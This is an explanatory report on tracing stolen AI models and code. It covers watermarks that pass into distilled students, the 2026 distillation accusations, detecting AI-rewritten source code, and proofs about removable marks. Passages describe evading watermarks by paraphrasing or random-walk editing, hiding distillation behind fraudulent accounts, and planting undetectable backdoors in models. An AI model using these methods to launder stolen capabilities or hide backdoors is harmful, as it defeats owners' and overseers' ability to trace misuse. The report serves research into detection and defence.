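LeaFBench counts distilled models as derivatives, but these models appear to have started from the weights of the models they are matched to, so their distillation was a kind of fine-tuning. The best weight test recognised every derivative in the collection, including the distilled models, but for those it recognised the starting weights, so the result does not appear to contradict the point above.

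Someone who has stolen a model's weights can also use distillation to hide the theft. The thief runs the stolen model privately as a teacher and releases only the student, so the owner has no copied weights to examine and no record of suspicious requests. The thief can also read the teacher's probabilities for every token, which carry more information than the text alone. But training a student costs money, and the student may be weaker than the stolen model.

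### Watermarks that pass to the student

A text watermark can carry over to a student model trained on the watermarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about the weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which word the model picks. The watermark instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can check whether a long passage fits the pattern. If the key favours "grey" after "cold and", a student trained on many watermarked replies may learn to prefer "grey" there too.

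*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that an owner can detect this inherited preference by counting favoured tokens in the student's output. If the owner knew which texts the student had trained on, query access was enough to get a p-value below 0.00001 when only 1% of those texts carried the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) puts the required share at 10% if the owner does not know the training texts. An owner who keeps the replies sent to suspicious accounts may therefore need much less watermarked text in the student's training data.

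The strength of the trace also depends on how the student is trained. In the same experiments, the p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the marked data and about 10⁻³⁵ after four. A form of fine-tuning related to LoRA, which uses fewer resources than full training, left a fainter trace, with a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ compared with 10⁻³² for full training.

Access to the student's weights allows a more direct test. *TextSeal* (2026) feeds the original marked replies to the student and records the token it gives the highest probability at each position. The test checks whether the key favours those tokens unusually often. It leaves out phrases repeated from earlier in the same reply, because the student could be copying them from the text, which would look like an inherited preference.

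Counting favoured tokens works poorly when several preceding tokens determine which tokens are favoured. Any particular sequence of three tokens is much rarer than any single token, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens are favoured after it. A low temperature also causes difficulty, because the teacher nearly always picks its most probable token and the watermark has few choices to influence. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, looked for a trace that did not depend on particular sequences recurring.

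They trained the same starting model twice, once on watermarked replies and once on unwatermarked replies from the same teacher. Each time, they recorded the total change in the weights. Call the change from watermarked replies Δ_total and the change from unwatermarked replies Δ_task. The part that only the watermark explains is

Δ_wm = Δ_total − (⟨Δ_total, Δ_task⟩ / ‖Δ_task‖²) Δ_task

For a model with two weights, Δ_total might be (3, 1) and Δ_task (2, 0). The inner product is 6 and the squared length of Δ_task is 4, so the formula subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1). When the researchers moved a student's weights a short way along the leftover direction, the watermark became undetectable, but it survived much larger moves along Δ_task. Later training mostly moves a model's weights in directions like Δ_task, which may be why the watermark persists.

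Their test, WM-Basin, needs only query access to the suspect model. The investigator asks it questions on one subject and passes the replies to a small model called a probe. For each reply, the investigator calculates the gradient that would make the probe more likely to write it, then averages these gradients. The investigator does the same with text from the teacher, watermarked once with the real key and once with each of many decoy keys. All models' replies to maths questions have a lot in common, so the test removes 100 directions in which the gradients of unmarked models vary most. It then ranks the keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's:

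p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

With 999 decoys, the real key gets a p-value of 0.001 if it ranks first and 0.005 if four decoys match or beat it. As with the test that shuffles hidden units, this p-value is exact, because if the suspect model never learned from text marked with the real key, that key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy.

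Chang and colleagues tried WM-Basin on 1,200 student models that had learned maths from one DeepSeek model. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning did not prevent detection. Further training on unmarked text weakened the trace, although an investigator with access to the weights could still find it easily. The students had at most 8.2 billion weights, and the simulated distiller did not know about the watermark.

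### Ways a watermark can fail to identify the teacher

A distiller who knows about the watermark can have another model rewrite the replies before training on them. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing every word removes the watermark from a text, which leaves the student model no pattern to learn. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes general rewriting, such as paraphrasing, from removal aimed at a particular watermark, which requires some knowledge of how that watermark works. The paper reports that targeted methods eliminated the inherited watermark.

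The distiller may not need the teacher's own reasoning. Many companies now hide it and show only an answer and a short summary. Chang and colleagues cite work in which researchers expanded such summaries into synthetic reasoning that gave student models much of the benefit of the original reasoning. If another model wrote the synthetic reasoning, most of the wording would come from that model rather than the teacher.

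Claude's watermark works only where several words would do equally well, so it is sparser in code, which often has to be exact. This is a weakness because Anthropic says coding was one of the main abilities that Chinese companies tried to extract. The watermark also depends on "a few" preceding words, so WM-Basin's 45% is probably a better guide to its detectability than the 79%.

Even a clear match does not show how the student's developer got the text. The developer might have used fraudulent accounts, bought a dataset, or collected replies that Claude's customers had published. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer, so it cannot be used to tell these possibilities apart.

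The watermark also would not expose a thief who privately used the stolen model to train another model, because the software that picks the tokens applies the watermark, and the thief would run different software. A pattern trained into the stolen model's weights, such as one that owners can plant in a model's French output, would still appear in its replies and might pass to a model trained on them.

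### Marks made for students, and habits nobody planted

Some newer marks are designed around what a student will learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a stand-in for the unknown student to estimate which tokens would leave the most detectable trace after training, and has the teacher choose those tokens. In maths, conversation and programming, this gave stronger evidence than earlier methods for the same loss of quality. It worked even when the student's architecture was unknown.

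*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting a teacher model's reasoning before anyone sees it. Instructing a language model to rewrite the reasoning made it much less useful for training, without lowering the teacher's own performance. The rewriting can also plant a mark, which was detected in student models trained on the reasoning with essentially no false alarms.

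A distiller may also use the teacher only to score the student's answers, so that the student never receives any text the teacher wrote. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass through the scores alone, with students picking up the marked forms of answer and ways of solving problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, but deliberate removal weakened it.

If the owner planted nothing, the remaining evidence is how well the student predicts the teacher's reasoning. In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) trained two sets of comparison models, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on correct answers, and checked which set a suspect model resembled more closely. With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and students based on Llama 3.2 3B, the test caught every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. At that level, an owner who tested 50 independent models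 would expect one false alarm. The method would be very expensive for a leading company's model because the comparison models would have to be of a similar kind. The owner would also need the suspect's token probabilities.

Models known to be independent are also becoming hard to find. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which tries to identify a student's teacher, says that most leading models may already have learned from one another. Its experiments therefore favour teachers and students from different US organisations, whose legal terms limit such copying. If supposedly independent models in a trial had learned from the teacher, the measured false positive rate would be wrong. An owner might also mistake a habit that many models share for one distinctive to their own model.

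### The evidence behind the accusations of 2026

The public accusations of 2026 rest mainly on a different kind of evidence, the developer's records of who prompted the teacher model. In a February letter, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. The letter described "new, obfuscated methods" (Defense One, 2026). According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack on Gemini the same month that involved 100,000 queries.

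Anthropic gave much more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them to distil Claude: DeepSeek through more than 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot AI through more than 3.4 million and MiniMax through more than 13 million. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

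Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched request data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

None of this required testing the resulting Chinese models. Account records can show who collected the replies better than such a test can, but they do not directly show what happened to the replies afterwards. The content of the requests provides some evidence of that. The DeepSeek accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against set criteria, both of which are useful for training. The totals are harder to check because, according to Anthropic, proxy services mixed distillation with unrelated customers'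 requests, so its figures depend on how well it separated them.

On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against US models. In it, the White House promised to share information with American companies but, Defense One reported, named no company accused of distillation. According to Just Security, the public debate had until then relied on disclosures by the targeted companies, and outsiders could not tell how much any Chinese developer depended on distillation.

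Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. According to Euronext, the company said operators linked to Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 26 per account per day if all the accounts were active throughout. An account with that much traffic could pass for an ordinary busy customer, so investigators look for payment details, timing and prompts that many accounts share.

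The government's most detailed account is the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published on 8 September. It added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had named, and listed the US models that each had allegedly used. It says, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The methods it describes again concern access: resold accounts, shared subscriptions, and requests rerouted when a company blocked one route. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary of the advisory, gives warning signs that also concern access.

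The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak support, because the advisory mentions billions of tokens, while Llama 2, an older model, was trained on about 2 trillion. Well-chosen examples of reasoning can have a large effect even in small numbers, but measuring that effect would require evidence about the student models or their training records.

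At least one of the advisory's claims has inconsistent dates. It says that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have misdated the campaign. The error makes it harder to link particular data to a particular model, but it doesn't refute the accusation.

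The advisory also recommends that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. SecureWorld says the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, different but correct ways of reaching an answer, and variations in style. If a company used a distinctive style only in replies to certain accounts, and a rival's model later showed the same style, the style could link the model to those accounts' records. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would receive worse answers without knowing it.

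### China's replies and the dispute over legitimate distillation

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the September advisory. Most replies have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the April allegations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September a spokesman described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

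China's Ministry of Commerce responded after US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. The ministry complained that the United States had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones to depend on them, and that many US companies distil Chinese models themselves.

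A short gap between releases is not strong evidence of independence, because a developer can add a teacher's replies late in training. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, a distiller can also switch to a new model within a day. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss because, as CyberScoop points out, the American companies themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training material.

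Both sides accept that distillation is a normal technique. Anthropic says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the US agencies call the method legitimate and useful. Anthropic and the agencies object to extracting a competitor's abilities on a large scale through false accounts, in breach of the terms of service and regional restrictions. Showing that this happened would not by itself show that it was unlawful.

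American companies also build on Chinese models. Newsday cites Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, which acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model. But Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. The advisory does not keep to this distinction. Its list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under a permissive licence for anyone to download and run.

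## Can stolen source code be recognised after it has been rewritten?

A thief who takes source code can have an AI model write new code that does the same job. Standard plagiarism detectors recognise lightly altered copies, but they often score a complete rewrite no higher than unrelated code. The owner may then have to rely on mistakes that appear in both programs, or on records of how the suspect code was written.

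### Code worth taking without the weights

Training code records how a developer filters data, adjusts the training process and recovers from hardware failures. A rival with its own chips and data could use it to skip expensive experiments. Serving code can make it cheaper to run other models of a similar design. Agent software gives a model tools for reading files and running commands, and controls what information goes into each prompt. It is often the easiest of the three to reuse, because a thief can connect it to another company's model.

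In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its agent software. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traced the leak to a debugging file in a routine update, which pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage. 9to5Google described the code as a valuable loss for the company.

A developer soon copied the code and used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to translate it into Python. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, by Engineer's Codex, reported that the translation, claw-code, had more than 75,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The theory was that Anthropic could not use copyright law to take down a version that an AI had rewritten from scratch.

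Anthropic at first had trouble removing even exact copies. Its takedown notice affected about 8,000 repositories because the one it named belonged to a network of copies connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. According to Analytics Insight, the company then limited the notice to one repository and 96 copies.

### A function and its disguise

*Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes four types of code clone. Type 1 clones differ only in comments and layout. Type 2 clones may also differ in names, data types or fixed values, and Type 3 clones also differ in some statements. Type 4 clones do the same job with a different structure. Translating a program into another programming language changes its text even more, and a programmer can recreate a program from a description without ever seeing the original code.

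This short Python function is meant to average a model's errors during training while ignoring extreme values:

```
def average_loss(losses):
    total = 0
    for x in losses:
        if x < 37.5:
            total += x
    return total / len(losses)
```

It contains a mistake. It leaves extreme values out of the total but still counts them when it divides, so for the values 1, 2, 3 and 100 it returns 6/4 = 1.5 instead of 6/3 = 2. A disguised version has the same mistake:

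```
def summarise(values):
    i = 0
    acc = 0
    while i < len(values):
        if 37.5 > values[i]:
            acc = acc + values[i]
        i = i + 1
    return acc / len(values)
```

A line-by-line text comparison finds no matches if every line has been changed. Plagiarism detectors ignore names and layout, so changing only those does not hide a copy. MOSS, a tool from Stanford University, computes hashes of short overlapping sequences of code and compares a sample of them, as *PasteTrace* (2025) explains. JPlag, another common detector, converts each program into a list of tokens, each recording the type of a program element, and looks for long runs that appear in both lists.

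A simplified version of JPlag would reduce the original function to *function, assign, loop, if, assign, return*, and the disguised one to *function, assign, assign, loop, if, assign, assign, return*. If the thief had changed only the names, the lists would be identical. Here the longest shared run is four tokens (*assign, loop, if, assign*), so a detector that ignored runs of fewer than five would report a similarity of zero. Real detectors need a minimum run length because short runs appear in almost every program. JPlag's default for Python is 12 tokens, according to Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*.

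Some tools undo common changes before comparing programs. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) presents Nocte, a tool for Java that represents a program as a graph. The graph combines a syntax tree, which shows how statements and expressions nest, with links showing which statements depend on which. Nocte then puts equivalent structures into a standard form, for instance by turning every "for" loop into a "while" loop, and deletes code that has no effect. A dependence graph would match the two example functions well, because in both the total depends on the same comparison with 37.5 and the result depends on the total and the length of the list.

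A software birthmark is a set of features that an investigator can extract from a compiled program without seeing its source code. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026) uses the set of short instruction sequences that appear anywhere in a program. The same idea applies to the token lists above. The original contains five different pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the disguised version contains those five plus *assign, assign*. The Dice index, which is twice the number of shared pairs divided by the sum of the two totals, is 2 × 5/(5 + 6) = 0.91.

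Birthmarks and other methods that compare compiled programs also have weaknesses. A different compiler can produce different instructions from the same source code, and a program translated into another language may use a different instruction set.

Authorship analysis looks for a programmer's habits, such as how they name variables or arrange loops. An AI rewrite largely replaces these with the AI's own. Moumoula and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues that uses coding style to detect AI-paraphrased code and identify the model responsible. This method could identify the AI that rewrote a program, but not the program's original owner.

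### Detectors tested on rewritten code

Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rewrite student programs using 15 different prompts. They produced about 75 rewritten programs for each of five assignments and measured their similarity to the originals with JPlag. The medians varied widely:

| Assignment | Rewritten program and its source | Unrelated programs |
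|---|---|---|
| PROGpedia-56 | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| PROGpedia-19 | 54.6% | 5.1% |
| Homework-5 | 41.3% | 12.0% |
| TicTacToe | 28.2% | 6.1% |
| Homework-1 | 19.7% | 9.9% |

An instructor would notice most of the rewritten PROGpedia programs. But in Homework-1, a quarter of the rewritten programs were less similar to their source than two unrelated programs typically are to each other.

Inserting useless statements, a cruder disguise, lowered the median for TicTacToe to 5.3%, but removing those statements before the comparison raised it to 99.5%. Nocte was similarly effective against mechanical restructuring but made almost no practical difference against GPT-4's rewrites, probably because a language model can make changes that fixed rules can't reverse.

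Fedorov and colleagues had better results with birthmarks. They gave 352 Java files to three newer models, one file at a time, and asked for versions with different syntax and structure. Birthmarks made from pairs and triples of instructions worked best. With the Dice index, the average score was 0.946, where 1 means the test catches every copy and clears every unrelated file. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's rewrites were the hardest to recognise. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each threshold after seeing the results. They also took the unrelated files from other projects, so the trial does not show how often the test would wrongly flag a program written independently for the same purpose.

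Machine-learning detectors try to recognise programs that do the same thing even when their structures differ. Xu and colleagues tested 14 detectors, including four prompted language models, on code before and after applying 51 kinds of mechanical change that preserve a program's behaviour. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most real matches and most of its reported matches are correct. The other ten detectors scored above 90% in 25 tests on unaltered code, and in 21 of those tests the changes lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. On solutions to Google's Code Jam programming contest, the score of a detector called CodeBERT fell from 94% to 20%, while the best prompted model's score fell only from 99.8% to 91.4%.

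A perfect score on that contest data would not be evidence of copying, because the correct answer is "match" whenever two programs solve the same problem. *HyClone* (2025) has the same problem. It uses a language model to pick out likely matches, then runs both programs on the same inputs to check that they agree, but independently written programs for the same task should often agree too.

Searching a large body of code for unknown copies is harder still. *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* (Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a commercial codebase, only about 40% of the matches flagged by the best single model were correct, and about 47% of those flagged by the best combination of models. Somebody has to read the flagged code and argue that it was copied. *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (2026) quotes the principle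 that "the argument for plagiarism should stand on its own", whether a program or a person first noticed the resemblance.

### Rewriting a whole project

Moumoula and colleagues studied the disguise that matters most for a stolen codebase, a complete rewrite by a coding agent with access to the original. Three agents, running on Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, each rewrote six open-source Python projects of 900 to 10,000 lines. They rewrote every project three times with a new architecture, producing 54 rewrites. No human edited the code. The median rewrite took 30 minutes, plus 20 minutes for the agent to repair it, and 46 of the 54 then passed tests that compared their output with the original's.

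JPlag gave 42 of the 54 rewrites a similarity score below 25%. Code from different projects scored up to 10.5%, and 22 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own source. The tests ran only 20% to 58% of the original projects' code, so some rewrites that passed may have been incomplete. The projects were also much smaller than Claude Code, which has 500,000 lines, although stronger agents than the ones used were available in 2026.

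Scores varied greatly even when the task was the same. One Claude model rewrote a project called Algo three times, and the rewrites scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. For every combination of project and agent, at least one of the three attempts scored below 25%. A thief could therefore make several rewrites and publish the least similar one. A high score is still good evidence of copying, but a low score is weak evidence either way.

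The researchers then looked for subtler traces, such as the external libraries a program uses, its distinctive text strings and its numerical constants. On average, 48% of an original's traces also appeared in its rewrites, compared with 13% in unrelated projects. But new programs that one of the researchers wrote for the same six tasks, without copying, were just as similar to the originals. Anyone who writes a face-swapping program, for example, will probably use the same image-processing libraries. The comparison is limited because there was only one independent program for each task, and its author had read the originals. It still shows that an owner should compare the suspect code with independent programs for the same task before calling a resemblance suspicious.

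### Clean rooms and the chardet dispute

Companies have long used a "clean room" to reproduce a program without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that never sees the code writes a new program from the specification. Compaq cloned the start-up software of IBM's personal computer this way in 1982 (Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*). The work used to take teams of engineers weeks or months, but coding agents can now do a version of it in hours.

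In March 2026 this led to a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects a file's text encoding. Mark Pilgrim had released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for over a decade, used Claude to write a new version and released it under the much more permissive MIT licence. Pilgrim objected that Blanchard knew the old code too well for this to be a clean-room rewrite.

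Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation, but argued the result mattered more than the process. JPlag measured a similarity of at most 1.29% with the previous version, compared with 80–93% for other releases. Blanchard also said he had started the work in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code.

The score is lower than any of Moumoula and colleagues' 54 rewrites received, which fits Blanchard's account, but their lowest was 1.8%, so the difference means little. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation into another programming language would also score very low, yet most people would agree that it derived from the original. Willison, however, quotes Richard Fontana, who helped write the current LGPL. Fontana saw no basis for applying that license to the new version because nobody had identified any protected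 material that survived from the old one.

The most specific evidence came from the plans Claude followed during the rewrite, which Blanchard had published. Willison found that they showed Claude consulting a file from the old codebase that listed character sets. Claude had probably also seen chardet during training, and a clean room that keeps the original code out of an agent's workspace does not remove what the model has already learned.

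A programmer who understands what *average_loss* does can write a different function that does the same thing, but nobody understands a model's billions of weights well enough to write a different set by hand that works equally well. So to disguise them, a thief has to alter the existing weights or distil the stolen model into a new one.

### Shared mistakes, constants and records

A mistake can be better evidence of copying than correct code, because the task does not require the mistake. Someone writing the program from scratch would have little reason to divide by the wrong count in *average_loss*, or to choose 37.5 as the limit. Suppose one programmer in 50 would make a particular mistake. If three such mistakes were independent, the chance of all three appearing in a program written from scratch would be 1 in 125,000.

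Shared mistakes may have a common cause other than copying. Two programmers can misread the same manual, borrow from the same public example or use the same AI model. Maisch and colleagues found that AI-generated programs for one assignment resembled one another more than the students' programs did, so two companies that rely on the same coding tool might also make the same mistakes. An owner can check whether that tool makes the mistake when it has not seen the stolen code.

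An agent that rewrites stolen code and tests its work against the original's output will tend to reproduce any mistake that the tests cover, while other mistakes may disappear. A thief can also ask the agent to find and fix bugs.

A project's commit history, the dated record of changes to its code, can show whether its developers worked towards a design gradually or produced it all at once. Code that appears suddenly is weaker evidence of copying than it used to be, since agents can now write a whole program in an afternoon. A developer can also edit the history before showing it to anyone. The owner's access logs are harder for an outsider to alter, and can show who downloaded which files and when, but not what happened to the files afterwards.

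In Moumoula and colleagues' experiment, the only evidence that the agent had worked from the original code was the record of its session, including its prompts and the contents of its workspace. They suggest that companies selling coding agents could provide such records. But a thief who ran an open-weight model on private computers would leave no record with any company. If the rewritten code also stayed on those computers, the owner would have nothing to compare with the original.

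## Does theory rule out a mark that cannot be removed?

Experiments can show that a planted mark survives the attacks researchers have tested, but only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. Some proofs show that a thief can always remove a certain kind of mark, and others show that a mark is hard to find or remove. All depend on assumptions about what the mark changes and what the thief knows, and none shows that a stolen language model is impossible to identify.

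### Marks that leave a program's function unchanged

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it is hard to understand but still does the same job. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, defined a type called an indistinguishability obfuscator. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The researchers proved that if an efficient obfuscator of this type exists, a thief can use it to remove any mark that leaves a program's function exactly unchanged. The proof has three steps:

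1. The thief obfuscates the marked program. The result still computes the same function as the unmarked original, because neither the marking nor the obfuscation changed it.
2. Suppose somebody also obfuscated the unmarked original, after padding it to the length of the marked program. The owner's detector would almost never find a mark in the result, because a useful detector must clear programs that nobody marked.
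3. If the detector found the mark in the thief's version noticeably more often, it would be an efficient way to tell the two obfuscated programs apart. By definition no such way exists, so the detector must almost always miss the mark in the thief's version too.

The thief doesn't need to know the owner's key or where the mark is. In 2001 nobody knew whether such an obfuscator could exist, but Enterprise Times' *can a computer program be unintelligible yet still work* (2020) reported a construction by three researchers. The construction isn't necessarily practical for a language model, because the definition allows a program's size to grow by any polynomial in its original size. If the size were squared, a program with 100 billion parts would become 100 billion times larger.

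The same argument applies to natural fingerprints in the weights, because obfuscation would hide how the original program was arranged but not how the model behaves. If the service reported token probabilities, an investigator with query access could compare the suspect model's with the owner's and find that they matched almost exactly on every prompt. An independent model would not match this closely, so the thief would have removed the mark without disguising the model.

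A thief can remove some marks of this kind without an obfuscator. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* describes hiding a message in the choice between equivalent sets of weights. The message survives fine-tuning and quantisation almost perfectly, but a thief who knows all the function-preserving changes involved can apply them again and scramble it. The owner might still recognise the stolen model by other means, but would lose the message, which could have shown whose copy had leaked.

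The proof does not cover a mark that changes the function even slightly. A secret prompt with a secret reply is such a mark, because the marked and unmarked models answer that prompt differently. The two programs in the proof then compute different functions, so their obfuscated versions no longer have to look alike. Barak and colleagues point out that an obfuscator might even help the owner by hiding where the mark altered the program.

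*Publicly Verifiable Software Watermarking* (Cohen, Holmgren and Vaikuntanathan, 2015) later confirmed that this exception matters, obtaining strong positive results by letting the marked program's function differ slightly from the original's. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* studies marks for pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. These marks are meant to ensure that a thief who removes them no longer has a program that works on even a small fraction of inputs.

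This is plausible for pseudorandom functions because nobody can learn one from examples of its output. Language models lack that property, since distillation can copy much of what they do. Barak and colleagues note that anyone who can learn a function exactly by querying a program can write a new program for it, without the mark. They also proved that no marking method can meet a stricter standard of security for every program, because a thief can recover the original code of some contrived programs from any marked version. This doesn't rule out a good mark for a particular model.

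### Marks in a model's output

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that any text watermark can be removed without making the text noticeably worse if the attacker has two abilities. The first is judging whether a reply is as good as the original. The second is making small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and that, over many rounds, can turn any good reply into any other.

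The attacker keeps changing the reply and rejects any change that makes it worse. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random choice from all the good replies, so it no longer depends on the owner's key. The detector will then flag it no more often than it flags unmarked text, so if the false positive rate is 1%, the altered reply escapes detection at least 99% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works. The reply's meaning can also change, because a different essay that would get the same grade is good enough. The attacker would have nothing to change if a prompt had only one acceptable answer, but that answer couldn't carry a watermark in the first place.

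Zhang and colleagues tried this on three watermarks in text from Llama 2 7B. For all three, the average detection score fell below the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level, and GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly higher.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, questioned whether real attackers have the two abilities. They altered texts over 100 to 1,000 rounds, then asked language models which of two originals each had come from. With harder cases passed to stronger models, the answers were correct in all 4,555 trials, so the altered texts were still far from random choices. The best automatic judge of quality scored only about 77% against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, or about 10% if success also required human reviewers to agree that the quality was intact.

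The attack was harder in these experiments than the theorem might suggest, but the results do not refute the theorem. The attacker does not need to pass the origin test, because an altered text can lose its watermark while remaining recognisable as a version of the original. Zhang and colleagues also expected both abilities to become easier to obtain as models improved, and the models used in the 2025 experiments are now well behind the best.

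The theorem covers marks in a model's output, and Zhang and colleagues treat marks in weights as a separate problem. A thief who runs a stolen model as a service could hide an output mark by altering every reply this way, but each reply would need many edits and quality checks, and the weights would remain unchanged.

A thief might also try a similar process on the weights themselves, making small changes and keeping those that do no harm. The argument would carry over only if these changes could, with reasonable effort, produce models with no trace of the original. The evidence so far suggests they would not, since Llama 2's derivatives remained easy to recognise after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

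### Marks that a thief cannot find

A thief who can't tell whether a model has a mark may not know whether an attempt to remove it has worked. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable, provided that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard. They were concerned about dishonest suppliers of classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject". An owner could use the same techniques to plant a mark.

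One of their designs uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The planter adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Someone with only query access and limited computing power cannot find any input on which the marked and unmarked models differ.

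Seeing some of the signed inputs does not help anyone make new ones, so an owner could reveal one in court without using up the mark. With ordinary secret prompts, using up the mark this way is a serious problem. But a thief with the weights may be able to find the checker and remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network so that its gradient is always zero. Further training by gradient descent, the usual method, then leaves the weights unchanged, but a thief can still edit them directly.

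Their other design hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the weights. It works for small networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. The planter draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling these weights from ordinary random weights would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points) that cryptographers believe is hard.

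This backdoor is much easier to copy. The planter activates it by adding the same secret key to any input, so anyone who sees one such input can learn to activate the backdoor with others. The paper left open whether one backdoor could be both hidden from a reader of the weights and impossible to copy, and whether the hidden pattern would survive gradient descent. Language model training normally adjusts the weights in every layer, so the proof does not apply directly to language models.

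A mark that nobody can find may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first detecting them. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n (keeping only the remainder after dividing by n) but gives wrong answers for some inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y, a user can choose a random number u and ask for (x + u) + (y − u). With n = 10, x = 2, y = 3 and u = 4, the program adds 6 and 9 and returns the correct answer, 5. The user repeats this with different values of u and takes the most common answer. The program never has to handle the original question, so a backdoor tied to that question has no effect.

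The researchers proved similar results for prediction tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple functions, including linear functions and polynomials. Language has no known structure of this kind. The researchers also point out that such a method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than learning the task from scratch.

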